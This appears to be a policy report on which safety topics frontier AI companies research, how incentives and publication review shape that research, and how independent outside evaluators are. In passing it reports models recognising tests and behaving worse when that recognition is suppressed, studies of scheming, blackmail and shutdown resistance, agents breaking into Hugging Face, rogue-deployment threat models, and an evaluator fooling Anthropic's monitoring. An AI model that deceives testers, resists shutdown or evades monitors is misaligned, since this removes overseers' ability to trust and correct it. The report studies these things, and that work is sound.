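The best evidence on safety research itself comes from Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They identified 80 papers, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, that could help to build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Each paper either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there. They assigned each paper to the best-fitting of 11 categories, which they based on published research agendas and conversations with experts.

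| Category | Papers | What Delaney and colleagues expected from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (RLHF and its successors) | 31 | No clear reason to decline |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what a model's internal parts do) | 19 | No clear reason to decline |
| Robustness (behaving acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | No clear reason to decline |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No clear reason to decline |
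| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 2 | Continued neglect |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models made to misbehave so that people can study them) | 1 | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Continued neglect |
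| Control (staying safe even if a model is misaligned) | 0 | Some increase |

Human feedback accounts for 39% of the papers and interpretability for 24%, together nearly two-thirds. The effective number of topics is the square of the total number of papers divided by the sum of the squares of the number of papers on each topic. This is 6,400 / 1,530, or about 4.2 out of a possible 11.

The figure of 4.2 depends heavily on how the categories are drawn. The category "enhancing human feedback" covers RLHF, AI feedback and debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Splitting it into three roughly equal categories would raise the effective number to about 7.2. Whether to split it depends on whether the approaches share flaws. Dung and Mai think that RLHF and AI feedback would fail in nearly the same conditions, which is a reason to keep those two together. However, they think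 debate might expose a deceptive model that RLHF would miss.

The count of zero for multi-agent safety is also slightly misleading. Google DeepMind has a team that studies game theory and interacting agents, and has published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well such agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues know of this work and explain that their search left it out, for instance because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. Adding five such papers would raise the effective number only to about 4.6, so the overall picture would change little.

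A bigger problem is that companies don't publish all their research. Robustness research in particular can help attackers, so companies may have done much more of it than the ten papers suggest. Delaney and colleagues also counted only company papers from one period, so their data can't show whether the companies' research was narrower than that of other safety researchers or narrower than it used to be.

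*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers from both academic institutions and companies, using a broader definition of safety and reliability. After dividing credit for joint papers, it attributes the equivalent of 438 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 to academic institutions and 255 to companies. The company papers concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, with little on the risks of systems already in use. This finding agrees with Delaney and colleagues' results for companies, though the two studies' categories are too different for a direct comparison.

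### What the companies stood to gain

Delaney and colleagues also asked why a company would pay for each kind of research, partly to make up for the research that outsiders cannot see. They considered three incentives: improving the company's reputation with customers and recruits, helping it comply with regulation, and making its products more useful. They left out the values of staff and leaders because they found it unclear how these would affect the choice of topic and thought that growing profits might weaken them.

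Human feedback does well on all three. RLHF began as a safety technique, but it also trains a model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text, and it stops chatbots from insulting people. Within this category, they expected companies to prefer ready-to-use methods over speculative ones such as debate.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would go on neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design unless something changed, because they have little incentive to work on them. A company that builds a model organism, such as a deceptive model, in order to study it may alarm the public and may give regulators a reason to act. A court might also be readier to find a company negligent if it demonstrably knew how its products could go wrong. When several developers' systems cause harm together, nobody knows whom to blame, so no single developer has much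 reason to prevent it. Safety by design takes years to produce results, if it ever does, and could mean giving up deep learning.

The forecast about model organisms failed within about a year. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a model and had other researchers, who didn't know the goal, try to discover it. Researchers at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in late 2025, lists better techniques for training such behaviour into models among the reasons the team changed direction.

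Delaney and colleagues had partly hedged by noting that Anthropic's researchers pioneered this work and might continue it despite the company's incentives. But the incentives probably changed too. By 2025, ordinary models were showing signs of scheming and of detecting when they were being tested. A company that has to audit such a model needs to practice on cases where it already knows the answer, which model organisms provide.

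Research on safety by design has gone roughly as predicted. The Google DeepMind team reported some progress in 2025 on models that are interpretable by construction, but saw no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for frontier models. Most of the substantial funding has come from outside the companies. The British government's research agency ARIA put £59 million into a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and Canada and Germany have backed Bengio's LawZero. The wider field may therefore still work on topics that the companies neglect.

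There is little evidence on whether multi-agent safety has been neglected. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* describes research on the safety of AI agents as notably absent from company papers up to March 2025, despite the boom in agents. That points towards neglect, but agent safety is only loosely related to multi-agent safety because most of it concerns a single system acting on its own. A few papers are enough to refute a forecast of neglect, as they did for model organisms, but confirming one requires a full count of papers. For 2025 and 2026, that would mean repeating the original search and sorting the results into the same 11 categories.

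Some of the increases they expected happened. By the end of 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had investigated deception, blackmail and resistance to being shut down in real models, work that falls under honesty and power-seeking. The mix of topics can evidently change fast when models start doing something new, so the 4.2 figure for 2022 to 2024 is a poor guide to what the companies work on now.

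### Whether a shared community explains the sameness

The companies' incentives explain the 31 papers on human feedback rather well, but they explain the 19 on mechanistic interpretability badly. Few customers notice interpretability research, and its benefits for products are indirect. Regulation is a possible motive because, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out, the law requires some decisions to be explainable. But Delaney and colleagues suspected that the topic's popularity owed more to the history and values of Anthropic, which wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers, than to what companies in general want.

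Another possible explanation, which Transformer lays out in some detail, is that safety researchers resemble one another because they belong to the same small community, whoever employs them. Many of the programmes that train alignment researchers are funded by a close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Most of the researchers live around San Francisco or London, where their friends and partners often work at a frontier company or a safety nonprofit. Many publish first on the online forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, which doesn't grant membership just for working on alignment professionally. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at ordinary machine learning venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working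 with them.

A community like this can easily mistake agreement for evidence. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on scheming AI to the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into what the animals did. According to the paper, a small, overlapping group of authors made most of the claims about scheming, and they already believed very powerful AI was close. Insularity also wastes effort. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle language, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't follow the academic literature.

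If company incentives cause the crowding, it should be weaker among researchers the companies don't pay, but if a shared community causes it, the same crowding should appear at nonprofits and universities.

Interpretability has certainly attracted many researchers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but most worked elsewhere, at nonprofits such as Apollo Research and FAR AI and at universities including MIT and Harvard. In McAleese's count, the interpretability start-up Goodfire has about as many people as Google DeepMind's whole technical safety effort. Students and funders added to the demand. Transformer quotes two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, on why their colleagues took up the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

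This fits what Klinger and colleagues found in AI at large, where research at the most prestigious universities was about as narrow as Google's. But companies could still be partly responsible for the narrowing, because Anthropic is also one of the community's most influential members. Its papers and its chief executive's essays can draw outsiders towards a topic even if the company has no commercial reason to do so.

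Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thinks that is roughly what happened. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the attention a method gets should depend on its results, not primarily on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Their main objection to mechanistic interpretability is that a large AI model is a complex system, like the weather, and nobody forecasts the weather by following each molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would have to leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases in which the model is most likely to do something dangerous.

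They also review past studies. Saliency maps are supposed to show which parts of an image a model relied on, but a 2020 study found that they barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2021, researchers thought they had found what a neuron in a language model responded to, but the pattern disappeared on a different set of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a large model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

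The article's criticism of the methods is stronger than its claim about Anthropic and the grantmakers, for which it offers no evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest another cause, that mathematically minded people like the idea of complete understanding. The article recommends representation engineering, a rival way of reading and changing a model's internal states. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge of where the money should go.

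### Google DeepMind's partial retreat

The article appeared in May 2025, shortly after Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar view of one leading method, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller model used to break down a model's internal activity into separate concepts that a person can recognise. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, following Anthropic's lead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether they could help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from those seen in training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are about the simplest tool available, and the team put aside fundamental work on the method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who included members of the same team, likewise found that simple methods could match sparse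 autoencoders on several other tasks.

At the end of the year the team went further and gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would choose problems closer to making advanced AI safe and check its progress on measurable tasks. The favourite example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the pattern of internal activity that went with this recognition, they saw misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. They got their best results from a pattern computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better.

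Google DeepMind's team retreated from one ambition within interpretability but still studies the insides of models. It calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing it. It says sparse autoencoders remain useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it no longer believes they deserved as much of the field's effort as they got.

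The episode counts against the more pessimistic versions of the monoculture worry. A company team took up a popular method, tested it, published an embarrassing result and moved away from the method, all within about two years. Nothing suggests that the team did so for commercial reasons, although work that helps to audit a model before release is presumably easier to justify to an employer than work that might become useful in a decade.

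It also shows how researchers can stay concentrated on one approach for too long. The team says it lost time in 2024 because it judged sparse autoencoders by how faithfully they reproduced a model's internal activity, when nobody knew what a given score was worth. Many others working on the method used the same kind of measure, so they were unlikely to notice one another's mistake. The team now urges interpretability researchers in industry and academia to adopt its new approach. If most of them do, the field will be relying on a different shared judgement about what counts as progress, and it will again need some researchers who reject that judgement.

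## Tracing how company priorities shape what gets studied

A frontier company can influence what safety researchers study without forbidding any topic. Researchers need computing power, models to work on and permission to publish, and most of them want to do work their colleagues value. The company controls much of this for its own staff and some of it for outsiders. It is much harder to tell how much that control has changed the field's research. The most detailed comparison of company and university papers finds smaller differences than one might expect.

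### How an employer's interests could reach the field

Company priorities shape research most directly through researchers' choice of projects, even without orders from above. Richard Ngo worked at Google DeepMind and later at OpenAI. In the comments under *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), an essay on the history of alignment research, he says he thinks people want a prestigious, well-paid job and, once they have it, tend to do work that people there approve of. He says similar motives played a large part in his joining OpenAI. Another commenter objects that Paul Christiano and Jacob Hilton both left OpenAI for a small organisation that works on theory, which is hard to explain this way.

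The best test would follow the same researchers through several jobs. If they change topics after joining a company and change back after leaving, the employer is probably responsible. Comparing company researchers with researchers elsewhere gives weaker evidence, because people who already prefer practical work may be more likely to apply to companies.

Computing power determines which projects can go ahead. A company's records of how much each team requested and received would show whether projects that help its products get a larger share of what they request. Outsiders seldom see such records, but they can check a public promise of computing power, such as the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team.

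Outside the companies, a shortage of computing power may push researchers towards other topics. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at about 1.2 million papers in 25 areas of machine learning from 2012 to 2021. In areas where terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in abstracts, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73%, and in language modelling it fell by 2.76%. This could be because academics leave topics that need more computing power than they have, or because companies move into those topics faster than universities do, and the figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

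Outside researchers also depend on the models that companies choose to release. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. To test whether releases affect safety research in the same way, one could check whether outside papers on a safety topic increase after a company makes a model available and drop after it withdraws one.

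Some research needs data that only AI companies have. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* lists users' conversations, safety incident reports, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, and internal test results. Academics can sometimes get access through a partnership, but the company typically requires them to get its approval before publishing.

Grants could have a similar effect. A company that pays for outside research can pick the proposals it likes, and applicants may adjust their proposals in advance. If grantees work on the company's favourite topics, that is weak evidence that the grants influenced them, since the company may have chosen them for that reason. A fairer test would compare the later topics of researchers who narrowly won a grant with those of researchers who narrowly missed one. In AI research generally, Gnewuch and colleagues found only small differences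 between the citations of industry-funded papers and those of other papers. This is mild evidence against a strong effect, but it is of little use for judging the effect of grants for safety research.

### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project, also has the fullest comparison of topics. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had at least one author from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington).

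To find the papers on safety and reliability, the researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing", which removed about half of the papers. They then had an OpenAI language model check the rest, which left 1,178 papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. A language model also put each paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or ethics and bias. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the researchers divided the credit by number of authors, so a company with two of four authors got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

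The companies' generative AI papers of all kinds averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers, and Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the top four universities combined. In safety, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. After adjusting for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the 1% most cited. The companies' lead in safety is probably larger than the data show, because the data omit the main paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. That paper has about 13,000 citations.

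Citations of company papers don't by themselves show that the companies set the field's agenda, because researchers cite papers for many reasons. They may have used the model a paper describes, or want to show that the paper is wrong. Timing would be better evidence. If university papers on a topic usually become more common after a company publishes on it, and seldom before, the universities are probably following the company's lead.

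Strauss and colleagues also argue that companies neglect the harms of AI products already in use. They searched all the generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety, for keywords on eight high-stakes subjects. About 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and about 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578) matched. The percentages in this table are their counts divided by those totals.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
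|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations (invented facts) | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

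The gap is small. The five companies could have closed it with about 26 more papers in total over five years. It comes entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. On the other five subjects combined, the companies published slightly more for their size than the universities did, mainly because they wrote more about accuracy, which customers care about. Only about a quarter of the medical papers and a fifth of the finance papers counted as safety research. Universities have medical and business schools, so some of the gap may just reflect who works there.

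Persuasion and flattery made up about 0.4% of papers at both the companies and the universities, so commercial pressure can't fully explain why these topics get so little study. Studies with human participants are the natural way to find out how an AI system affects its users. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 safety and ethics researchers, most of them academics, what kept them from doing such studies. The respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One of the 17 people interviewed had given up on a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Several had advisers or institutions that saw little value in studies with human participants. One interviewee at a nonprofit worried that companies have a business incentive to make their models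 look robust, but university researchers with no product to sell also have good reasons to avoid studying people.

The sample leaves out nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, as well as the government institutes, so it compares companies with universities and doesn't represent the whole field. It also ends in March 2025.

Strauss and colleagues think the field should study AI products in everyday use, and they describe the concern with human extinction as an ideology that has drawn attention away from present harms. They therefore count it as a failing that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. Someone who mainly fears that AI systems will escape human control could be fairly pleased with the same findings, especially as safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and only 12% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues blame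 the companies' choice of topics on the concern with extinction as well as on commercial motives. If they are right, part of the pattern would remain even if the same researchers worked somewhere else.

### What publication review keeps out of the record

Counts of published papers omit work that companies never released. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer how policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. Researchers who expected a refusal became reluctant to start a project. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

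A small filter on what gets studied or published can distort the shared record even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers test a safety method in 20 experiments, and it works in ten of them. Reviewers release nine of the successes but only five of the failures. Outsiders then see the method work in 9 of 14 experiments, or 64%, when the true rate is 50%. Now suppose the researchers can guess which experiments will go badly, and skip four of the ten that would have failed. If reviewers release half of the remaining six failures, outsiders see 9 successes in 12 experiments, or 75%. The skipped experiments also leave no unpublished reports that someone might find later.

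The testimony comes from very few people, and former employees may remember the worst cases best. A similar account from a second company makes it more believable. Under Ngo's essay, someone who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 recalls that the team wanted either positive attention or none. The safety team could publish more only after months of internal lobbying, and even then the material had to be positive. The resistance came mainly from middle managers, who didn't realise that highly capable AI might be close, and it weakened as the subject became respectable. Some of the filtering may therefore have come from ignorance more than from a plan to hide risks.

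Companies also hold back research to protect their commercial lead. In the same discussion, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, admits to publishing less than before. Some of the work is too routine to be worth a paper, some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and some would make models more valuable, so publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who want to win the commercial race. Withholding this last kind of work matters a good deal for the field, because other developers would readily use a safety method that also improves a product if they knew about it.

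Counts of public papers offer some support but are hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024, and cited press reports that the company was holding work back for competitive reasons. But output from Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington also declined. Those universities have no AI product to protect, so something else must explain part of the drop.

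Researchers outside the companies also withhold results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided not to publish its research by default, for fear of helping people build more capable AI. In a comment on Ngo's essay, a member of a Prague research group says that in early 2023 the group had ideas about giving language models room to write out their reasoning, and left them unpublished for the same reason. The group got little credit for this and had trouble raising money for some time. Withholding by either side can keep useful methods from the rest of the field, but only the companies have much reason to withhold a result because it makes one of their products look unsafe.

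Measuring the filter directly would require a list of a company's projects, written before anyone knew the results, and a record of what happened to each. Medicine has roughly this kind of list for clinical trials.

### How large sponsor bias is in medicine

Medicine is the best place to measure such an effect, because thousands of trials report who paid for them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would.

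Cochrane found no difference between the sponsored studies and others in most of the usual signs of poor method. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed less often with their own results, so a reader who checked only the methods would miss the bias.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies sponsor trials of better drugs. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. Unpublished trials explained an important part of this difference, and requiring researchers to register trials in advance may help reduce it.

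The bias doesn't always go the same way. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments with cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger effects in the studies without industry money. Favourable conclusions were still somewhat more common in the industry-sponsored studies (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28), though the difference could be due to chance. A plausible reason for the smaller industry estimates is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know whether the drug works. Similarly, an AI company has a strong interest in learning the truth about its model before release, even if it would prefer not to make it public.

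The figure of 1.27 does not apply directly to AI safety. A drug trial tests whether the sponsor's product works, so everyone knows which result the sponsor wants. A paper showing that a model deceives its users might hurt the company that built it, or it might make the company look honest and its model look impressively capable. The medical studies also measure bias in results, while the worry about research agendas is mostly about which questions researchers choose to study. Oostrom's method could still be useful. If a company and an outside group ran the same safety test on the same model many times, and the company regularly reported better results, that would be good evidence of sponsor bias.

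### When safety research improves the product

Ngo argues that safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gradually came to count almost anything that made models more useful as "alignment research", until the term lost most of its meaning.

Ngo's history starts around 2018, when Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In practice, they mostly worked on a first step, RLHF, which trains models using human ratings. By Ngo's account, the later steps hardly happened, but RLHF turned out to be extremely useful. Human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model trained with RLHF, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

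Several alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could search the internet, partly because a model that looks things up might be more honest. It became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model, and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant so that there would be something to align. Ngo sees safety work advancing capabilities in the same way now, as researchers build AI systems to do alignment research that will presumably be good at other AI research too.

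It is uncertain how much difference this work made. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo's main evidence against this is the InstructGPT comparison, but InstructGPT may have learned to produce answers that its particular raters preferred. Ngo first thought this hardly mattered, then conceded in the comments that it could greatly reduce the advantage. He objects that people who said they were advancing safety faster than capabilities ended up doing something else, and that hardly anyone criticized them for it. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

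The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replies that good safety research is almost bound to improve products, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment problems. They also argue that it makes scientific sense to study a simple method like RLHF before a complicated one. If debate between two AI systems seemed to work, researchers who hadn't tried RLHF couldn't tell whether the debate had helped or only the human ratings had. And today's models do much less damage than they could, mostly because they refrain from it. The writer is defending their own job, but the argument about baselines doesn't depend on who makes it.

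Safety techniques that make models better also have a practical advantage, because even developers who don't care about safety will adopt them. Developers will adopt a technique that makes a model slower or less capable only if a law requires it or they are unusually conscientious.

But such developers would probably have paid for this work anyway. Another commenter points out that companies will eventually fix any problem that customers or politicians can see. Safety researchers who fix it two years early gain some time but give up two years of work on problems that nobody has an incentive to notice. Someone else replies that extra work on visible problems can still help, because a company may consider a problem worth some effort but not worth delaying a release. Both points seem right. They suggest that a funder should usually leave product-friendly safety work to the companies, unless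 there is a specific reason to think they will do too little of it.

Researchers can sometimes check how far a safety topic overlaps with ordinary AI progress. *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with general capability, according to a researcher who worked on it. On those benchmarks, a developer can expect a better score just by building a more capable model. The underlying problems can still be important, but the correlation is a reason to doubt that they need scarce safety researchers.

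Delaney and colleagues found 80 company safety papers, 31 of them on human feedback, which the companies had commercial reasons to fund. Some of those 31 papers probably added knowledge that the market would not have produced, but assuming that all of them did would overstate the companies' contribution to safety.

### Findings that embarrassed the companies

Companies publish quite a lot that is awkward for them, so commercial priorities don't completely control what they publish. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people had used Claude to commit recruitment fraud, develop malware and run networks of fake social media accounts for political influence campaigns. It also said it expected more such abuse as AI agents improved. Strauss and colleagues, who are critics, cite this report but complain that it didn't lead to enough research on safeguards.

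During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One commenter on Ngo's essay mentions the break-in as the kind of incident that makes executives and politicians pay attention. OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet for long, since the victim was another company, so its disclosure is weaker evidence of openness than some others.

The cases outsiders couldn't have discovered are more telling. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse once researchers suppressed its ability to recognise tests, a finding that required access to the model's internal activity. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, though it could have dropped the method without doing so.

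These examples show that companies don't suppress all bad news, but they don't show what proportion companies publish. In the example of the 20 experiments, the public heard about five of the ten failures. Anyone who read about those five could easily have believed that the company published everything.

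## Judging whether outside evaluators are independent and numerous enough

If a company publishes only five of its ten failed experiments, an independent evaluator has to find out about the other five. Several organisations do this kind of work, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of them work inside the companies. These evaluators publish unwelcome findings, but they see only what the companies agree to show them, and there are probably too few evaluators to investigate every serious incident in depth.

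### Five questions to ask about an evaluator

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to ask about each separately:

- Who employs the staff? An employer decides what they work on and whether they keep their jobs.
- Who pays for the work? An evaluator that needs a company's next contract has a reason to please it.
- Who grants access to models, data and staff, and can they take it away?
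- Who can stop, delay or redact the report?
- Where do the staff come from, and where do they go next? Someone who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to embarrass it.

A company may be able to veto an evaluator's report, delay it, possibly until the model is already in use, or redact particular facts. Redaction does much less harm if the evaluator may tell readers that something important is missing.

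| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Itself, a nonprofit | Itself | British government |
| Money | Donors; takes no company payment for evaluations, but accepts free use of models | Also promotes a monitoring product | Taxpayers |
| Access | Each company decides | Each company decides | Each company decides |
| Publication | Companies can redact non-public information, and METR can say whether this mattered | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect | The institute can publish, and companies also report some of its results |
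| Staff | Several came from frontier companies | A co-founder left for Goodfire | Its chief scientist came from Google DeepMind |

METR has the strictest published rules about money. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that it had never taken payment from frontier companies for running evaluations. According to its fundraising page, it also cannot accept donations from frontier company employees or at their direction. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars in a large investigation.

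METR's personal ties to AI companies are harder to regulate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw.

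METR's published work doesn't look like that of a captive evaluator, though the criticism of the arrangement is fair. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR also published a result unflattering to Anthropic. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company as part of this work and disabled or fooled its existing monitoring systems with modest effort.

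Apollo Research's financial independence is harder to judge because it promotes a monitoring product called Watcher alongside its evaluations. Anyone relying on an Apollo report needs to know whether the company it evaluated is also a customer.

The UK institute doesn't depend on companies or donors for its budget, although a government may want to stay on good terms with companies it hopes will invest in the country. It relies on the companies for access as much as the other evaluators do. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It named the UK institute, METR and Apollo among its testing partners. OpenAI reports their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, and it decides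 what is relevant.

Without a law that requires audits, any of the three can lose its access if a company changes its mind.

### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research argued for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a model can do serious damage while only the company is using it, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending prompts from outside.

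In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The arrangement had begun by mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions, a point Boero treats as the main news in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

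Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. It has held early talks with Hugging Face. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish than METR does. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic, so it may not meet that standard.

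Gyges objects to the comparison with banks because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't shut out its supervisor. Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, since it can tell the public that Anthropic is doing something dangerous but can't order the company to stop.

The first big test of the publication terms came within three weeks. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not yet doubled the pace. METR had access to the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two, a difference that only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a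 factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for someone worried about a race, but withholding the information also suits a business. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't examine it.

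### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire. The four groups have quite different tasks.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | What is known of the terms |
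|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); a test of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
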